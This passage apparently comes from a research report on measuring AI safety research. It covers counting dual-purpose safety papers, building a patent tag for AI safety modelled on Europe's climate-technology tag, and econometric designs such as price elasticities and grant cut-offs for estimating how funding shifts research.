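The easiest test is to remove the doubtful topics and recalculate the share. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 company safety papers, of which 31 were about human feedback, so removing that topic leaves 49. Some benchmarks for robustness and honesty also track capability, and removing the 10 robustness papers and three honesty papers as well leaves 36. That figure is too low because it excludes work on jailbreaks, but it gives a lower bound.

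Analysts should choose which topics to remove before seeing how removing them changes the result, and should do the calculation for every year. Dual-purpose work may grow faster than other safety research because it is useful in products.

Moving these papers from safety to capability changes the safety count proportionally far more than the capability count. Gan's model of an AI company starts with 5 per cent of computing power in safety research and 50 per cent in capability research. If two fifths of that safety research actually advanced capability, moving it would cut safety research by 40 per cent, to 3 per cent of computing power, but raise capability research by only 4 per cent, to 52 per cent of computing power.

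The same is true of the elasticities in the earlier example, where safety papers rose from 100 to 120 and capability papers from 600 to 780. Suppose 39 of the original 100 safety papers and 55 of the later 120 were dual-purpose. Counting these as capability research lowers the safety elasticity from 0.45 to 0.16 and raises the capability elasticity only from 0.65 to 0.66.

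## Patents: what the classification codes record and how to add a safety category

Companies that publish few papers still file patents, and patent offices sort every patent by technology. No office has a category for AI safety, so the number of safety patents can't simply be looked up. The European Patent Office (EPO) built a category for climate technology, and much of its method would work for AI safety.

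### How a patent gets its codes

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, the numbered sentences that set out what others may not make or use without permission. The patent office gives the document one or more codes for its technical content. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, runs one set of codes, the International Patent Classification (IPC). The European Patent Office (EPO) and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) launched a more detailed set, the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), in 2013.

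In both schemes, each successive part of a code narrows the subject. In G06N 3/094, G stands for physics, G06 for computing and G06N for computers based on specific models, such as neural networks. Group 3/08 covers how neural networks learn, and 3/094 covers adversarial learning. General machine learning has the code G06N 20/00.

A search for these codes misses a lot of AI. According to USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026), an invention that uses a neural network without describing the network itself is classified only under its field of application. A scanner that finds tumours with a standard network may therefore have a medical code but no G06N code. The search can miss safety work for the same reason, such as a monitor that uses a standard network to detect when a driving system is failing.

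Codes also change, which makes trends hard to interpret. WIPO (2025) dates the international code for explainable AI to January 2023, and Patent Classification Explorer dates the code for adversarial learning to 2023. Older documents have these codes only if an office reclassified them, and offices are behind with that work. WIPO's *Report* (2026), the record of a meeting of classification experts, describes plans to move documents to default codes automatically because of a backlog from revisions made between 2009 and 2016. A count by code may therefore jump in 2023 without any change in the amount of research.

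### Finding AI patents

WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* supplements the classification codes with keywords. For each branch of AI, it lists codes and search terms, such as "overfitting" and "stochastic gradient descent" for machine learning. It has no branch for safety. CSET's method for finding AI patents also combines codes and keywords. Such searches return few irrelevant patents but miss many relevant ones.

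The USPTO instead trained classifiers to produce its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which contains scores for 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. Each document gets eight scores, none of which is for safety. They cover machine learning, vision, language processing, speech, evolutionary computation, AI hardware, knowledge processing, and planning and control.

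Each classifier was trained on two groups of patents. The seeds were documents that several classification systems all placed in the relevant branch of AI. The anti-seeds were chosen at random from documents with no close link to the seeds through citations, codes or shared applications. These groups contain few difficult cases, so for the latest edition graduate students labelled 1,147 documents for which a model's predictions were most uncertain. The classifiers use BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text, to process the abstract and claims.

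Accuracy is modest, even when people do the labelling. On documents drawn at random from outside the training set, the first edition had 41 per cent precision and 38 per cent recall, while USPTO examiners had 35 per cent precision and 82 per cent recall.

The latest edition reports a precision of 68 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent, but these figures come from only 30 documents, all of which the two editions labelled differently. In a larger review of 300 documents that only the newer edition labels as AI, 39 per cent were AI. The newer edition labels 1.11 million documents as AI that the first did not, and both editions label another 1.18 million as AI. If the 39 per cent holds for all the additions, about 680,000 of them are wrong. That is 30 per cent of the documents the newer edition labels as AI in the years both cover, even if every label the two editions share is right.

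In these figures, a document counts as AI if any of its eight scores reaches 50 per cent. Pairolero and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 86 per cent for estimating the total volume accurately. Anyone reporting the safety share of AI patents should state the threshold used, because the lower one inflates the denominator.

Other totals differ even more. For 2020, CSET's method yielded just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide, while the first edition of the USPTO's dataset, at a threshold of 35 per cent, included nearly 150,000 documents in the United States alone. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports that IFI Claims, a patent data company, counted 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025. But the Japanese patent office (JPO) gives a worldwide figure of 122,511 for 2023, two years before the total first passed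 100,000 by IFI's count.

### The codes nearest to safety

Several codes overlap with safety research, but none would work as a safety category.

| Code | What it covers | Problem as a safety label |
|---|---|---|
| G06N 5/045, explainable AI | Explaining a system's reasoning to users in diagnosis or decision support | Includes tools for finding faults in other machines |
| G06N 3/042, knowledge-based neural networks | Combining networks with rules or other knowledge, including to explain or control a network | Most combinations have other purposes |
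| G06N 3/094, adversarial learning | Deceptive inputs, ways to detect them, and defences | Puts attacks and defences together |
| G06N 3/092, reinforcement learning | Learning by trial and error, including reward functions | Covers a whole field of capability research |
| G06F 21, computer security | Protecting computers, programs and data | Mostly has nothing to do with AI |

The code for explainable AI is an imprecise marker of safety research, though it is the most tempting one to use. Its official list of synonyms includes "fault", "abnormal" and "alarm", so it also picks up systems that explain why a pump has broken. It misses some explanation methods too, because combinations of neural networks with knowledge-based models are classified only under G06N 3/042.

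The code for adversarial learning is an even less reliable sign of safety work, because its definition covers methods for stealing a model as well as methods for protecting one. It also lists Wasserstein losses, a technique best known from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing with a second network. WIPO's *Patent trends update in GenAI* (2026) counts 5,200 patent families (sets of documents for the same invention, often filed in several countries) on such networks published in 2025. If even a tenth of them had the code, they would add more than 500 inventions with little connection to safety.

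The computer security code, G06F 21, is mostly too broad to use as a safety category, and USPTO's *CPC Definition G06F* (2025) assigns computing based on specific models to G06N instead. An invention that protects the server running a model may therefore be classified under G06F 21, while one that makes the model itself resist attacks is classified under G06N. A document can have both codes, but a search for only one will miss some of the relevant patents.

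### Existing counts

One arXiv search and three web searches for patents on safe, trustworthy and explainable AI found no count of safety patents specifically. The searches didn't cover Chinese-language sources or include separate queries for fairness and robustness patents.

The closest result comes second-hand from *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), which quotes a Chinese research academy as saying that, by April 2022, privacy accounted for 63 per cent of global AI patents, interpretability for 10 per cent and fairness for 6 per cent. These are more likely percentages of patents on trustworthy AI, because it is very hard to believe that almost two thirds of all AI patents were about privacy. If so, they don't measure safety's share of AI patents. ETO's definition would also exclude most of the privacy patents, the largest group.

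PatSnap, which sells patent data, lists 5,665 records under G06N for a query on explainable AI, 1,777 under G06F and 1,136 under health informatics. A patent family can appear in several classes, so these counts can't be added to get a total. They are raw search results and probably include many patents that only mention explanation. Still, they suggest that a search for explainable AI patents should include classes other than G06N.

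Language models can label AI patents on a large scale. Researchers have fine-tuned one on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds and applied it to patents granted in the United States and China. It identifies AI patents in general, but the same approach could be used for safety with similar training data. Organisations other than patent offices can also create new categories. IFI Claims, for example, reports that 9 per cent of AI applications in 2025 concerned agentic AI, up from 5 per cent in its previous study.

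### How Europe tagged climate technology

Climate technologies fall under many different ordinary codes, because a wind turbine, a heat pump and a low-carbon cement have little in common technically. The EPO therefore created an additional tag, Y02, for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it.

The EPO began by defining the categories. Its *Climate change mitigation technologies* says that experts inside and outside the office helped, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The EPO's *Finding sustainable technologies in patents* (2016) adds that the experts used technical guidelines from the panel and from the UN climate convention.

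Expert examiners then turned each category into a search that combines CPC codes, IPC codes and keywords, according to the EPO's *Updates on Y02 and Y04S*. The office reruns these searches to keep the tags up to date. The tag doesn't replace any of a document's other codes, according to the USPTO's notes to the scheme, so it can cover documents from different parts of the classification without anyone having to reorganise it.

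According to Ménière's *EPO and climate change mitigation technologies* (2020), the scheme had almost 2,000 codes and more than 3 million documents by February 2020, including those under a smaller tag for smart electricity grids. Researchers could count climate inventions without each writing their own definition, and could link the counts to other data. For example, Ménière reports that industries making intensive use of climate technology patents directly provided 2.5 per cent of jobs in the European Union and 4.7 per cent of its GDP. The tag also helped economists study how prices and policy change the direction of research.

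AI safety would be harder to tag than climate technology. Engineers can usually estimate whether a device reduces emissions, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a patent makes AI safer, and no set of guidelines that most of the field accepts. However, Y02 also includes dual-purpose technologies, such as more efficient ways to burn fuel. These reduce emissions per unit of electricity but can also make fossil fuels more competitive, much as human feedback makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The EPO tagged these technologies anyway, and researchers can use the tag's detailed subcategories to exclude them.

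A tag can also become a permanent part of the classification. The EPO once marked nanotechnology with the tag Y01N, and its *Patent classification* records that the tag later became the regular class B82Y.

### Building a safety tag

A university or research institute could build a similar tag for AI safety without a patent office's permission.

1. **Collect seeds.** Find about 200 patents that two readers agree are safety inventions under a written codebook, spread across its topics. The USPTO could take its AI seeds from existing codes, but here people have to read the patents. Good places to look are the codes in the table above and patents that cite safety papers. Collect as many near misses, such as methods for stealing models, or AI that detects fires.

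2. **Expand the search.** Add patents that cite the seeds or that the seeds cite, along with other members of their families. Then add patents that share an unusual code with the seeds. The USPTO's method uses a ratio of 50 to decide which codes are closely linked to its seeds. If 6 of the 200 seeds (3 per cent) have a code that appears on 0.05 per cent of all patents, the ratio is 60, so every AI patent with that code becomes a candidate.

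Keyword searches can find more patents. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* used 13 terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk, including "robustness", "fairness" and "safety". The same project found that generic terms such as "safety" and "security" cause problems in searches of papers. They would cause more in searches of patents, because patents also cover lifts and payment cards. A keyword should therefore count only when it appears near words for an AI system, as in "unsafe model output".

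3. **Label the claims.** Give a language model the codebook, the independent claims (those that don't refer back to another claim) and the passage that states the problem. Ask it whether the claimed invention reduces harm from an AI system and, separately, whether it makes AI more capable. It should quote the words that support each answer. Use one label for each family, or an invention filed in five countries will count five times.

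4. **Have examiners audit the labels.** Two examiners should each read a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include rejected candidates and AI patents that never became candidates. They will disagree often. In the USPTO's review of 300 difficult documents, three reviewers each read a different hundred, and the fraction they accepted as AI ranged from 20 to 59 per cent.

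5. **Release an overlay.** Publish a file with each patent's number, family, two labels, scores and supporting quotation. Others can then join it to whatever patent data they use. After any change to the codebook or the model, relabel the whole collection and keep the old version available.

Only the candidates and a sample of the remaining documents need labels, so the task is much smaller than the USPTO's, whose classifiers took about 11 days to score 15.4 million documents.

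Official adoption of a safety category could take years. The expert meeting in February 2026 noted that large revisions of the international scheme often take that long, and that changes to the CPC need a defined business justification. But it also approved a non-binding catalogue of emerging technologies, with 11 main categories, to encourage early tagging. An overlay with a published audit would be useful evidence for anyone proposing a safety category for the catalogue.

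### One patent through the tag

UMNAI Limited's US patent 12,367,407, dated 22 July 2025, appears in *Explanation of inference steps*, Trea's list of patents under G06N 5/045. That code makes it a candidate for the safety category. Its listed title, which begins "Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety", is some further evidence, but it doesn't establish whose behaviour the invention predicts.

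The labeller has to decide from the independent claims whether a patent counts as safety. If the claims cover a monitor that predicts what an AI system will do and stops it from crossing a set boundary, the patent counts under ETO's definition, which includes monitoring and control. If they cover an AI model that predicts how a factory machine will behave, the patent probably doesn't count, because the AI is only a tool for making something else safer. Claims to an explainable model in general, with safety as one possible use, are borderline, because ETO lists explainability as a safety topic but a narrower definition might put the patent under reliability.

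The capability answer is separate, so the patent gets both labels if its claims also cover a way to make the model more accurate or cheaper to run. Its entry in the overlay would contain the patent number, the two answers and the phrase that describes what the boundary restricts, so that a reader who disagrees with a label can quickly find the reason for it.

Trea's next entry under the same code begins "Apparatus and method for diagnosing". That patent would also be a candidate, but it would be labelled as safety only if it diagnoses an AI system. Counting every patent under G06N 5/045 as safety would include both patents, regardless of what the second one diagnoses.

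### What patents miss

Most safety research never becomes a patent. Mathematical theory and discoveries about how a model works are hard to patent unless the applicant ties them to a technical use. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more useful if everyone can run them, and a company may publish a safety method freely because it wants competitors to adopt it. A low safety share of patents could therefore mean that safety researchers prefer papers to patents.

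Patent data also leave out work that companies keep secret, since a patent requires the applicant to disclose the invention. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims told IPWatchdog that some AI companies have large patent portfolios, while others hold a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. As with papers, secrecy distorts the measured safety share if companies hide safety work more or less often than other AI work.

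Patents also appear late. Offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so an invention funded by a grant in 2026 and first filed in mid-2027 would usually be published at the end of 2028. The USPTO's dataset ends with documents published in 2023. Most of its applications therefore date from before mid-2022, and it contains almost nothing that inventors filed in response to ChatGPT. Analysts should group patents by filing date, because the date an office grants a patent depends partly on how quickly the office works.

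A single company's filing campaign can also distort the count. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* finds that the Japanese company SoftBank had 2,985 generative AI patent families, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. That is about a fifth of the 14,100 families on large language models published worldwide in 2025, though SoftBank's may not all concern language models. A similar campaign in safety could multiply the number of safety patents in one year, even if the company had done little new research.

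Lawyers write patent claims broadly so that competitors can't avoid them with a small change. The claim for a filter that catches dangerous chatbot answers might describe "a method that scores an output and changes it when the score exceeds a threshold". The same words could describe a spam filter or a system that chooses advertisements. A labeller who reads only the claim will reject the patent, but may accept it after reading the description. The overlay should therefore record which part of the document supports the label.

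Patents have an advantage over papers for judging a funding programme, because applicants currently gain little from calling an invention safe. If a government offered tax relief or faster examination for safety patents, applicants would have a reason to relabel their inventions.

### Counting patents that cite safety papers

Researchers can also measure how much inventors draw on safety research without labelling any patents. Georgetown's corpus doesn't include patents, but one of its sources, The Lens, records which papers each patent cites. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses these records to count the patent citations to each article and rank it against others.

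An analyst with access to The Lens could match its data on patent citations to papers with ETO's public safety labels, then compare safety papers with other AI papers from the same year. If safety papers made up 3 per cent of AI papers from 2019 and received 2 per cent of the patent citations, they would average about two thirds as many patent citations per paper as AI papers overall. The fraction of papers with at least one patent citation is a useful second measure, because a few heavily cited papers can dominate the total.

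The result measures how much patents use safety research, whatever their purpose. A patent on a more engaging chatbot may cite the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences even if the invention isn't meant to prevent harm. Examiners also add some citations to show that a claim isn't new, so the inventor may never have read the cited paper. Safety inventions that cite no papers don't appear. Reading the claims of 200 randomly chosen patents that cite safety papers would show how many are safety inventions, and those could become seeds for the tag.

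## How clean-technology research turned labels into elasticities

Once every patent has a label, an economist can measure how much the number of patents with each label changes when an incentive changes. The best-developed example is research on clean technology, where the incentive is the price of energy.

### One energy price for everyone

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how energy prices affect energy-saving inventions. He used the US patent office's subclasses as labels. According to Popp (1999), a draft with the same title, he had to drop technologies without a clear subclass, so what the study could measure depended partly on the patent office's scheme.

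The outcome was each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans. If a change in the law leads inventors to patent 5 per cent more of everything, the shares stay the same.

Inventors responded quickly to the oil crisis of 1973. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) estimates a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies, so a lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices would eventually raise a technology's share of patents by about 3.4 per cent. The model assumes that inventors predict prices from a weighted average of past ones, with each year counting 0.829 times as much as the year after it. The elasticity in the first year is therefore 0.354 × (1 − 0.829), or 0.06, which is about a sixth of the long-run effect. Half the effect arrives after about 3.7 years. (Popp calls 3.7 years the mean lag and 4.9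 years the median, but by the formula 3.7 is the median and 4.9 the mean.)

Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since each discovery makes the next improvement harder to find. The regression therefore includes a citation-based measure of how useful earlier patents were to later inventors. When a simple time trend replaced this measure, the estimated price elasticity was negative. Estimates of the effect of safety funding could be wrong for the same reason if they used a smooth trend to represent everything else happening in the field.

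The design's main weakness is that all the inventors faced the same national energy prices, so a recession or a change in public opinion that coincided with a price change could have produced a similar pattern.

### A different price for each firm

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, solved this problem for cars by giving each firm its own fuel price. They used international classification codes to label patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for the internal combustion engine as dirty. To screen out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty ones.

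Ideally, each firm's fuel price would be an average over the countries where it expects to sell cars. Smaller firms don't publish sales by country, so Aghion and colleagues used the countries where each firm had sought patents between 1965 and 1985, reasoning that firms pay for protection where they hope to sell. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany gets a weight of two thirds on American prices and one third on German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. If American fuel prices then rise by 10 per cent and German prices don't change, the firm's average fuel price rises by 6.6 per cent. For five large carmakers, the weights mostly matched actual sales.

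The regressions cover 1986 to 2005. Because the weights come from earlier years, a firm's response to fuel prices can't alter its own weights. Oil costs much the same everywhere, so most of the differences in fuel prices between countries come from fuel taxes, which governments are unlikely to set based on one carmaker's research plans.

### The equation

For firm i in year t, the equation for clean patents is

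expected clean patents = exp(β₁ ln P + β₂ ln Sc + β₃ ln Sd + β₄ ln Kc + β₅ ln Kd + controls + year effect) × firm effect

A second equation, for dirty patents, has the same terms but its own coefficients.

- **P** is the firm's fuel price in the previous year. Because it enters as a logarithm, β₁ is the elasticity of patents with respect to the price.
- **Sc and Sd** are other firms' past clean and dirty patents, with more weight on countries where the firm's own inventors work.
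- **Kc and Kd** are the firm's own past clean and dirty patents. Each year's stock is that year's patents plus 80 per cent of the previous year's stock, so old patents gradually count for less.
- **The controls** include income per person and, in some versions, research subsidies and emission rules.
- **The year effect** absorbs whatever affects all firms at once, such as a worldwide jump in the oil price.
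- **The firm effect** absorbs lasting differences between firms, such as size.

Because the regression includes year and firm effects, β₁ depends on whether firms whose fuel prices rose more than other firms' also changed their patenting more. The exponential form can include years with no patents, unlike a regression on the logarithm of patents. The average firm had 0.08 clean patents a year, so at least 92 per cent of the yearly counts were zero.

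| Coefficient on | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Other firms' clean patents | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other firms' dirty patents | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Own clean patents | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Own dirty patents | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Suppose an industry produces 100 clean patents and 280 dirty ones a year, the average ratio in the data. A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices would change these to about 110 clean and 265 dirty. The total would fall by about 1 per cent, so the shift towards clean patents would be almost invisible without the labels.

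The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the clean elasticity runs from 0.24 to 1.70. Using fuel taxes alone instead of prices shrinks the clean elasticity to 0.40 and the dirty elasticity to −0.23. When Aghion and colleagues began the regression period in 1991, the dirty elasticity was −0.24 and no longer clearly different from zero.

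They also checked whether public concern about the climate might explain both the fuel taxes and the clean patents. Such concern would probably raise electricity prices too, but more expensive electricity makes electric cars less attractive. Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents and more dirty ones, as expected if firms were responding to running costs. This support is moderate, because the estimate for clean patents was only marginally significant and the estimate for dirty patents wasn't significant.

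Emission rules had no clear effect. But Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, designed a measure of how strongly such standards reward innovation and found that the standards did encourage zero-emission technology between 2000 and 2016. The two studies cover different years, so the measure may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, researchers may find that a policy had no effect only because they measured it badly.

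### How past patents build up the effect

Firms tend to continue with the technology they already know, which economists call path dependence. Doubling a firm's stock of dirty patents raises its yearly dirty patents by about 47 per cent and its clean ones by only 10 per cent.

It also makes the effect of a lasting price rise grow over time, because each year with fewer dirty patents leaves a smaller stock for the next year's inventions to build on. If one firm's fuel price rose permanently and other firms' patenting didn't change, the firm's dirty elasticity would eventually settle at about −0.57 / (1 − 0.56), or −1.3, more than twice the first year's effect.

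The size of this effect is uncertain because it is hard to separate from lasting differences between firms. A different statistical method gave a coefficient of 1.07 on a firm's own dirty patents, nearly double the main estimate, but Aghion and colleagues suspect that this method didn't fully remove those differences. Similarly, a laboratory may keep publishing safety papers because its earlier ones made new ones easier to write, or because it employs people who care about safety. A temporary grant would have lasting effects only in the first case.

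### Patents that are partly clean

Some inventions make petrol engines use less fuel. Each car pollutes less per mile, but cheaper driving may lead people to buy more petrol cars or drive further, so total emissions could rise or fall. Aghion and colleagues call patents on these inventions grey. They identified them by patent codes, such as those for fuel injection, with help from the European Patent Office's work on its climate tag and from interviews with engineers. They count grey patents as dirty in their main results but label them separately in another analysis.

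| Elasticity with respect to fuel price | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Grey | Counted as dirty | 0.28 |
| Dirty | −0.57 | −0.83 |

Labelling grey patents separately makes the fall in purely dirty patents steeper. The grey elasticity isn't clearly different from zero, and the clean elasticity is only marginally significant with three labels.

Counting grey patents as clean changes the estate more. Two earlier studies, including Popp's, had counted them this way. The other, on American cars, found an elasticity of about 0.4. Aghion and colleagues got 0.4 to 0.6 when they combined their clean and grey estimates to match that definition. Much of the apparent disagreement between 0.4 and 0.97 therefore came from how each study classified grey patents.

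The third label also revealed an effect of government research subsidies. When patents were labelled only clean or dirty, subsidies had no measurable effect on either kind. With the grey label added, a 10 per cent increase in subsidies was associated with about 0.8 per cent more grey patents, which makes sense because most of the money was for energy efficiency. If a safety funder's grants mostly produced work that improves both safety and capability, such as training on human feedback, a study without a "both" category might likewise find no effect.

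Hybrid cars are also hard to classify because they have a combustion engine but count as clean. Dropping them didn't change the main conclusion. Moving them to the grey category lowered the clean elasticity from 0.85 to 0.57, which was no longer significant, but the grey elasticity fell even more, so the contrast between clean and grey remained.

Even the purely electric label is open to dispute, because an electric car that runs on coal power isn't clean, and producers can make hydrogen from natural gas. Aghion and colleagues kept the label because they expect electricity and hydrogen to come from renewable sources in the long run, so the label depends on a forecast. Labelling a study of how models represent ideas as safety research depends on a similar forecast, that someone will eventually use the findings to make a system safer.

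### What a policy simulation needs

Aghion and colleagues used their coefficients in a simulation that updates every firm's stock of patents each year. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents overtakes its stock of dirty ones well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent rise in fuel prices brings that forward to 2020. When they removed the influence of past patents, the same price rise had a much smaller effect. This kind of simulation requires the price elasticities because they determine how much the policy shifts research.

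The theory behind the car study uses other quantities. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that combines clean and dirty inputs:

output = (clean^((ε−1)/ε) + dirty^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. The model also needs the chance that a research project succeeds in each sector, the size of the improvement when it does, the starting level of each technology and the rate at which people discount the future.

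Patent data help with some of these. The stocks of clean and dirty patents are a rough guide to how advanced each technology is, and the coefficients on past patents support the model's assumption that inventors build on earlier work in the same sector. The price elasticities depend partly on ε, but ε can't be calculated from them.

The model's policy implications depend heavily on ε. If clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, a temporary policy is enough, because clean technology eventually becomes good enough that researchers keep choosing it after the policy ends. If they are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If they are complements, so that using more of one makes the other more valuable, avoiding disaster requires ending long-run growth.

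It isn't obvious whether safety and capability research in AI are complements or substitutes. A driver chooses between an electric car and a petrol one, but a single AI product usually contains both kinds of research, and a more capable model may need better safeguards before anyone will buy it, which makes them look more like complements. A company might also choose between a narrow system that is easy to control and a general one that isn't, which makes them look more like substitutes. The claim that a short burst of safety funding would permanently redirect AI research depends on their being substitutes.

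The model also fixes the total number of scientists, so every researcher who moves to clean technology leaves dirty technology. Using the same assumption for AI would mean that safety research always displaces capability research, but whether it does is one of the things a funder wants to find out. The car regressions don't require this assumption, because they use separate equations for clean and dirty patents.

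Gan's 2026 model of an AI company gives an example with an elasticity of one half, which describes how much capability progress depends on computing power. Predicting the effect of a subsidy also requires a different elasticity, which describes how much computing power the company would move in response. Without an estimate like the one for fuel prices, a modeller has to assume a number for it.

### What a safety study would need instead

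| The car study had | A safety study would need |
|---|---|
| Clean and dirty patents, each with its own codes | Safety and capability papers, each with its own definition |
| Grey patents | Papers that are both |
| Fuel prices that vary by country, mostly because of taxes | Funding, costs or rules that vary between laboratories for reasons unrelated to their research plans |
| Each firm's patents by country before 1986 | Each laboratory's exposure to the incentive before it changed |
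| 3,412 firms and individuals over 20 years | Many research groups, observed for years before and after the change |
| Each firm's past patents of both kinds | Each group's past papers of both kinds, labelled by the same method |

Labelling is the easier part, since a language model could label every AI paper since 2010, though the labels would need an audit. The bigger obstacle is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. The study would probably have to follow university groups or individual researchers instead, and they may respond to incentives differently from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

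The incentive is harder still, because safety research has no equivalent of the fuel price. Grants are the nearest thing, but funders choose who gets them, often because the recipients already plan to do safety work. Grants are also easier to anticipate. Last year's fuel price is about the best available forecast of next year's, whereas funders announce programmes in advance, so researchers may change direction before any money arrives.

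However, a safety study might need less data than the car study, because the more an incentive varies, the fewer papers it takes to measure the response to the same precision. Fuel prices typically varied by only about 11 per cent once each country's average and the worldwide trend were removed. A grant that doubles a group's budget is a much larger change.

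## Designs for estimating how funding and policy shift AI research

No published study appears to have estimated the causal effect of funding or law on the amount of AI safety research. Counts of labelled papers show that safety papers multiplied while funders were spending more, but not how many of the papers exist because of the spending. Economists studying medicine, energy and defence have used four kinds of comparison to separate research caused by spending from research that would have happened anyway, and all four could work for AI if the data exist.

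| Design | What it compares | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant cut-offs | Applicants just above and just below the funding line | Near the line, winning is close to chance | Losers find the money elsewhere |
| Topic-specific calls | Scientists whose past work is nearer to or further from the topic, with more or less money on offer | Funders don't pick topics that scientists were about to take up anyway | Applicants borrow the words of the call |
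| Funding shocks | Exposed and unexposed researchers, before and after | Without the money, both groups would have changed alike | The funder chose people who were already changing |
| Event studies | People more and less affected by a law or product, year by year | Nothing else hit the more affected people at the same time | Several things happened at once |

### Applicants on either side of the funding line

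Winners of grants usually publish more than losers, but many would have done so without the grant, because funders try to pick the best. The difference in quality should be much smaller between the last applicant to win and the first to lose. In its simplest form, the regression is

later output = a + τ × won + b × distance from the line + error

where τ is the effect of the grant and b allows for better-ranked applicants producing more.

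Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied this design to US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set that number. Usually about ten firms competed for one or two grants. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, according to an earlier version of the study, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Once Howell allowed for whether a firm had won, its rank did not predict its later success, which makes the firms that narrowly lost a believable comparison for those that narrowly won.

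The effect on patents was larger. Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, found that the grant raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 per cent. Each earlier grant a firm had won reduced the effect by a fifth. A funder that keeps supporting the same safety groups might therefore get less for its money than one that finds new applicants.

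The report has no information on which technologies the patents cover. A firm could have used a solar grant to patent something for oil wells, so the 250 per cent measures how much firms invented, not whether the money changed what they worked on. A safety study with labels could measure this change in direction by running the regression twice, once for safety papers and once for capability papers. The 250 per cent is also not an elasticity, because calculating one would require knowing how much each firm already spent on research.

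Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) report an elasticity for health research in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They compared whole research areas instead of individual applicants. An area is a disease studied with a particular kind of science in one year, such as cancer studied through cell signalling in 1995. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists rank the applications in their field, and institutes responsible for each disease fund them in rank order until the money runs out. Because each committee ranks applications only against each other, two areas with equally good applications near the funding cutoff can receive different amounts of money.

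In an example from the study, two areas of cancer research each have five applications close to the line, and each application is for $2 million. If every application had an even chance of being funded, the expected funding would be $5 million per area. One area gets $4 million and the other $6 million, so their windfalls are −$1 million and +$1 million. Azoulay and colleagues calculated the windfall for 14,085 areas between 1980 and 2005, from the 25 applications on either side of each line, and used it to isolate the part of funding that was due to luck. They also controlled for the applications' scores.

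An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms. The average area had $40.6 million and 24.8 related patents, so the elasticity is

2.7 × (4.06 / 24.8) ≈ 0.44

with funding in units of $10 million. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.7 runs from about zero to 5.3, so even 25 years of data on the world's largest funder of medical research gave an imprecise answer. A regression without the windfalls gave 3.6 patents and an elasticity of 0.59, which is more precise but might partly reflect money going to promising areas.

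Two checks in the study by Azoulay and colleagues would be worth copying. To test whether public money was just replacing private money, they counted every private patent in an area's intellectual neighbourhood, including those that cite no NIH-funded paper. If the grants had only replaced company spending, this total wouldn't have risen. A safety study should likewise count all the safety papers on a topic, whoever paid for them. The second check was needed because better-funded areas might spread into new subjects and so get credit for more patents. Azoulay and colleagues repeated the analysis using only keywords that appeared in an area's papers every year, and found similar elasticities.

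Scientists can't respond to a windfall before it arrives, so estimates based on windfalls cover only what existing applicants do with unexpected money. They don't measure how many people enter a field because they expect money there, although many safety funders want to attract such people. A funder trying to attract capability researchers to safety could have a large effect that this design would miss.

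The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round is the natural place to try a cut-off study in AI. The institute, a charity, funded 37 of nearly 300 applications with about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk. The list of winners is public, but a study would also need the names and scores of the applicants who narrowly lost, which only the institute could supply. The area version of the design would be harder to repeat at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), where programme officers treat reviewers' rankings as advice and can fund out of order.

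Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost also assumes that the losers went without funding. In safety research, a few funders support many of the same people, so a second funder may well support a good proposal that the first one narrowly rejected. If half the narrow losers got equivalent money elsewhere, a grant that produced two extra papers would appear to produce one. Researchers should therefore track each loser's later funding as well as their papers.

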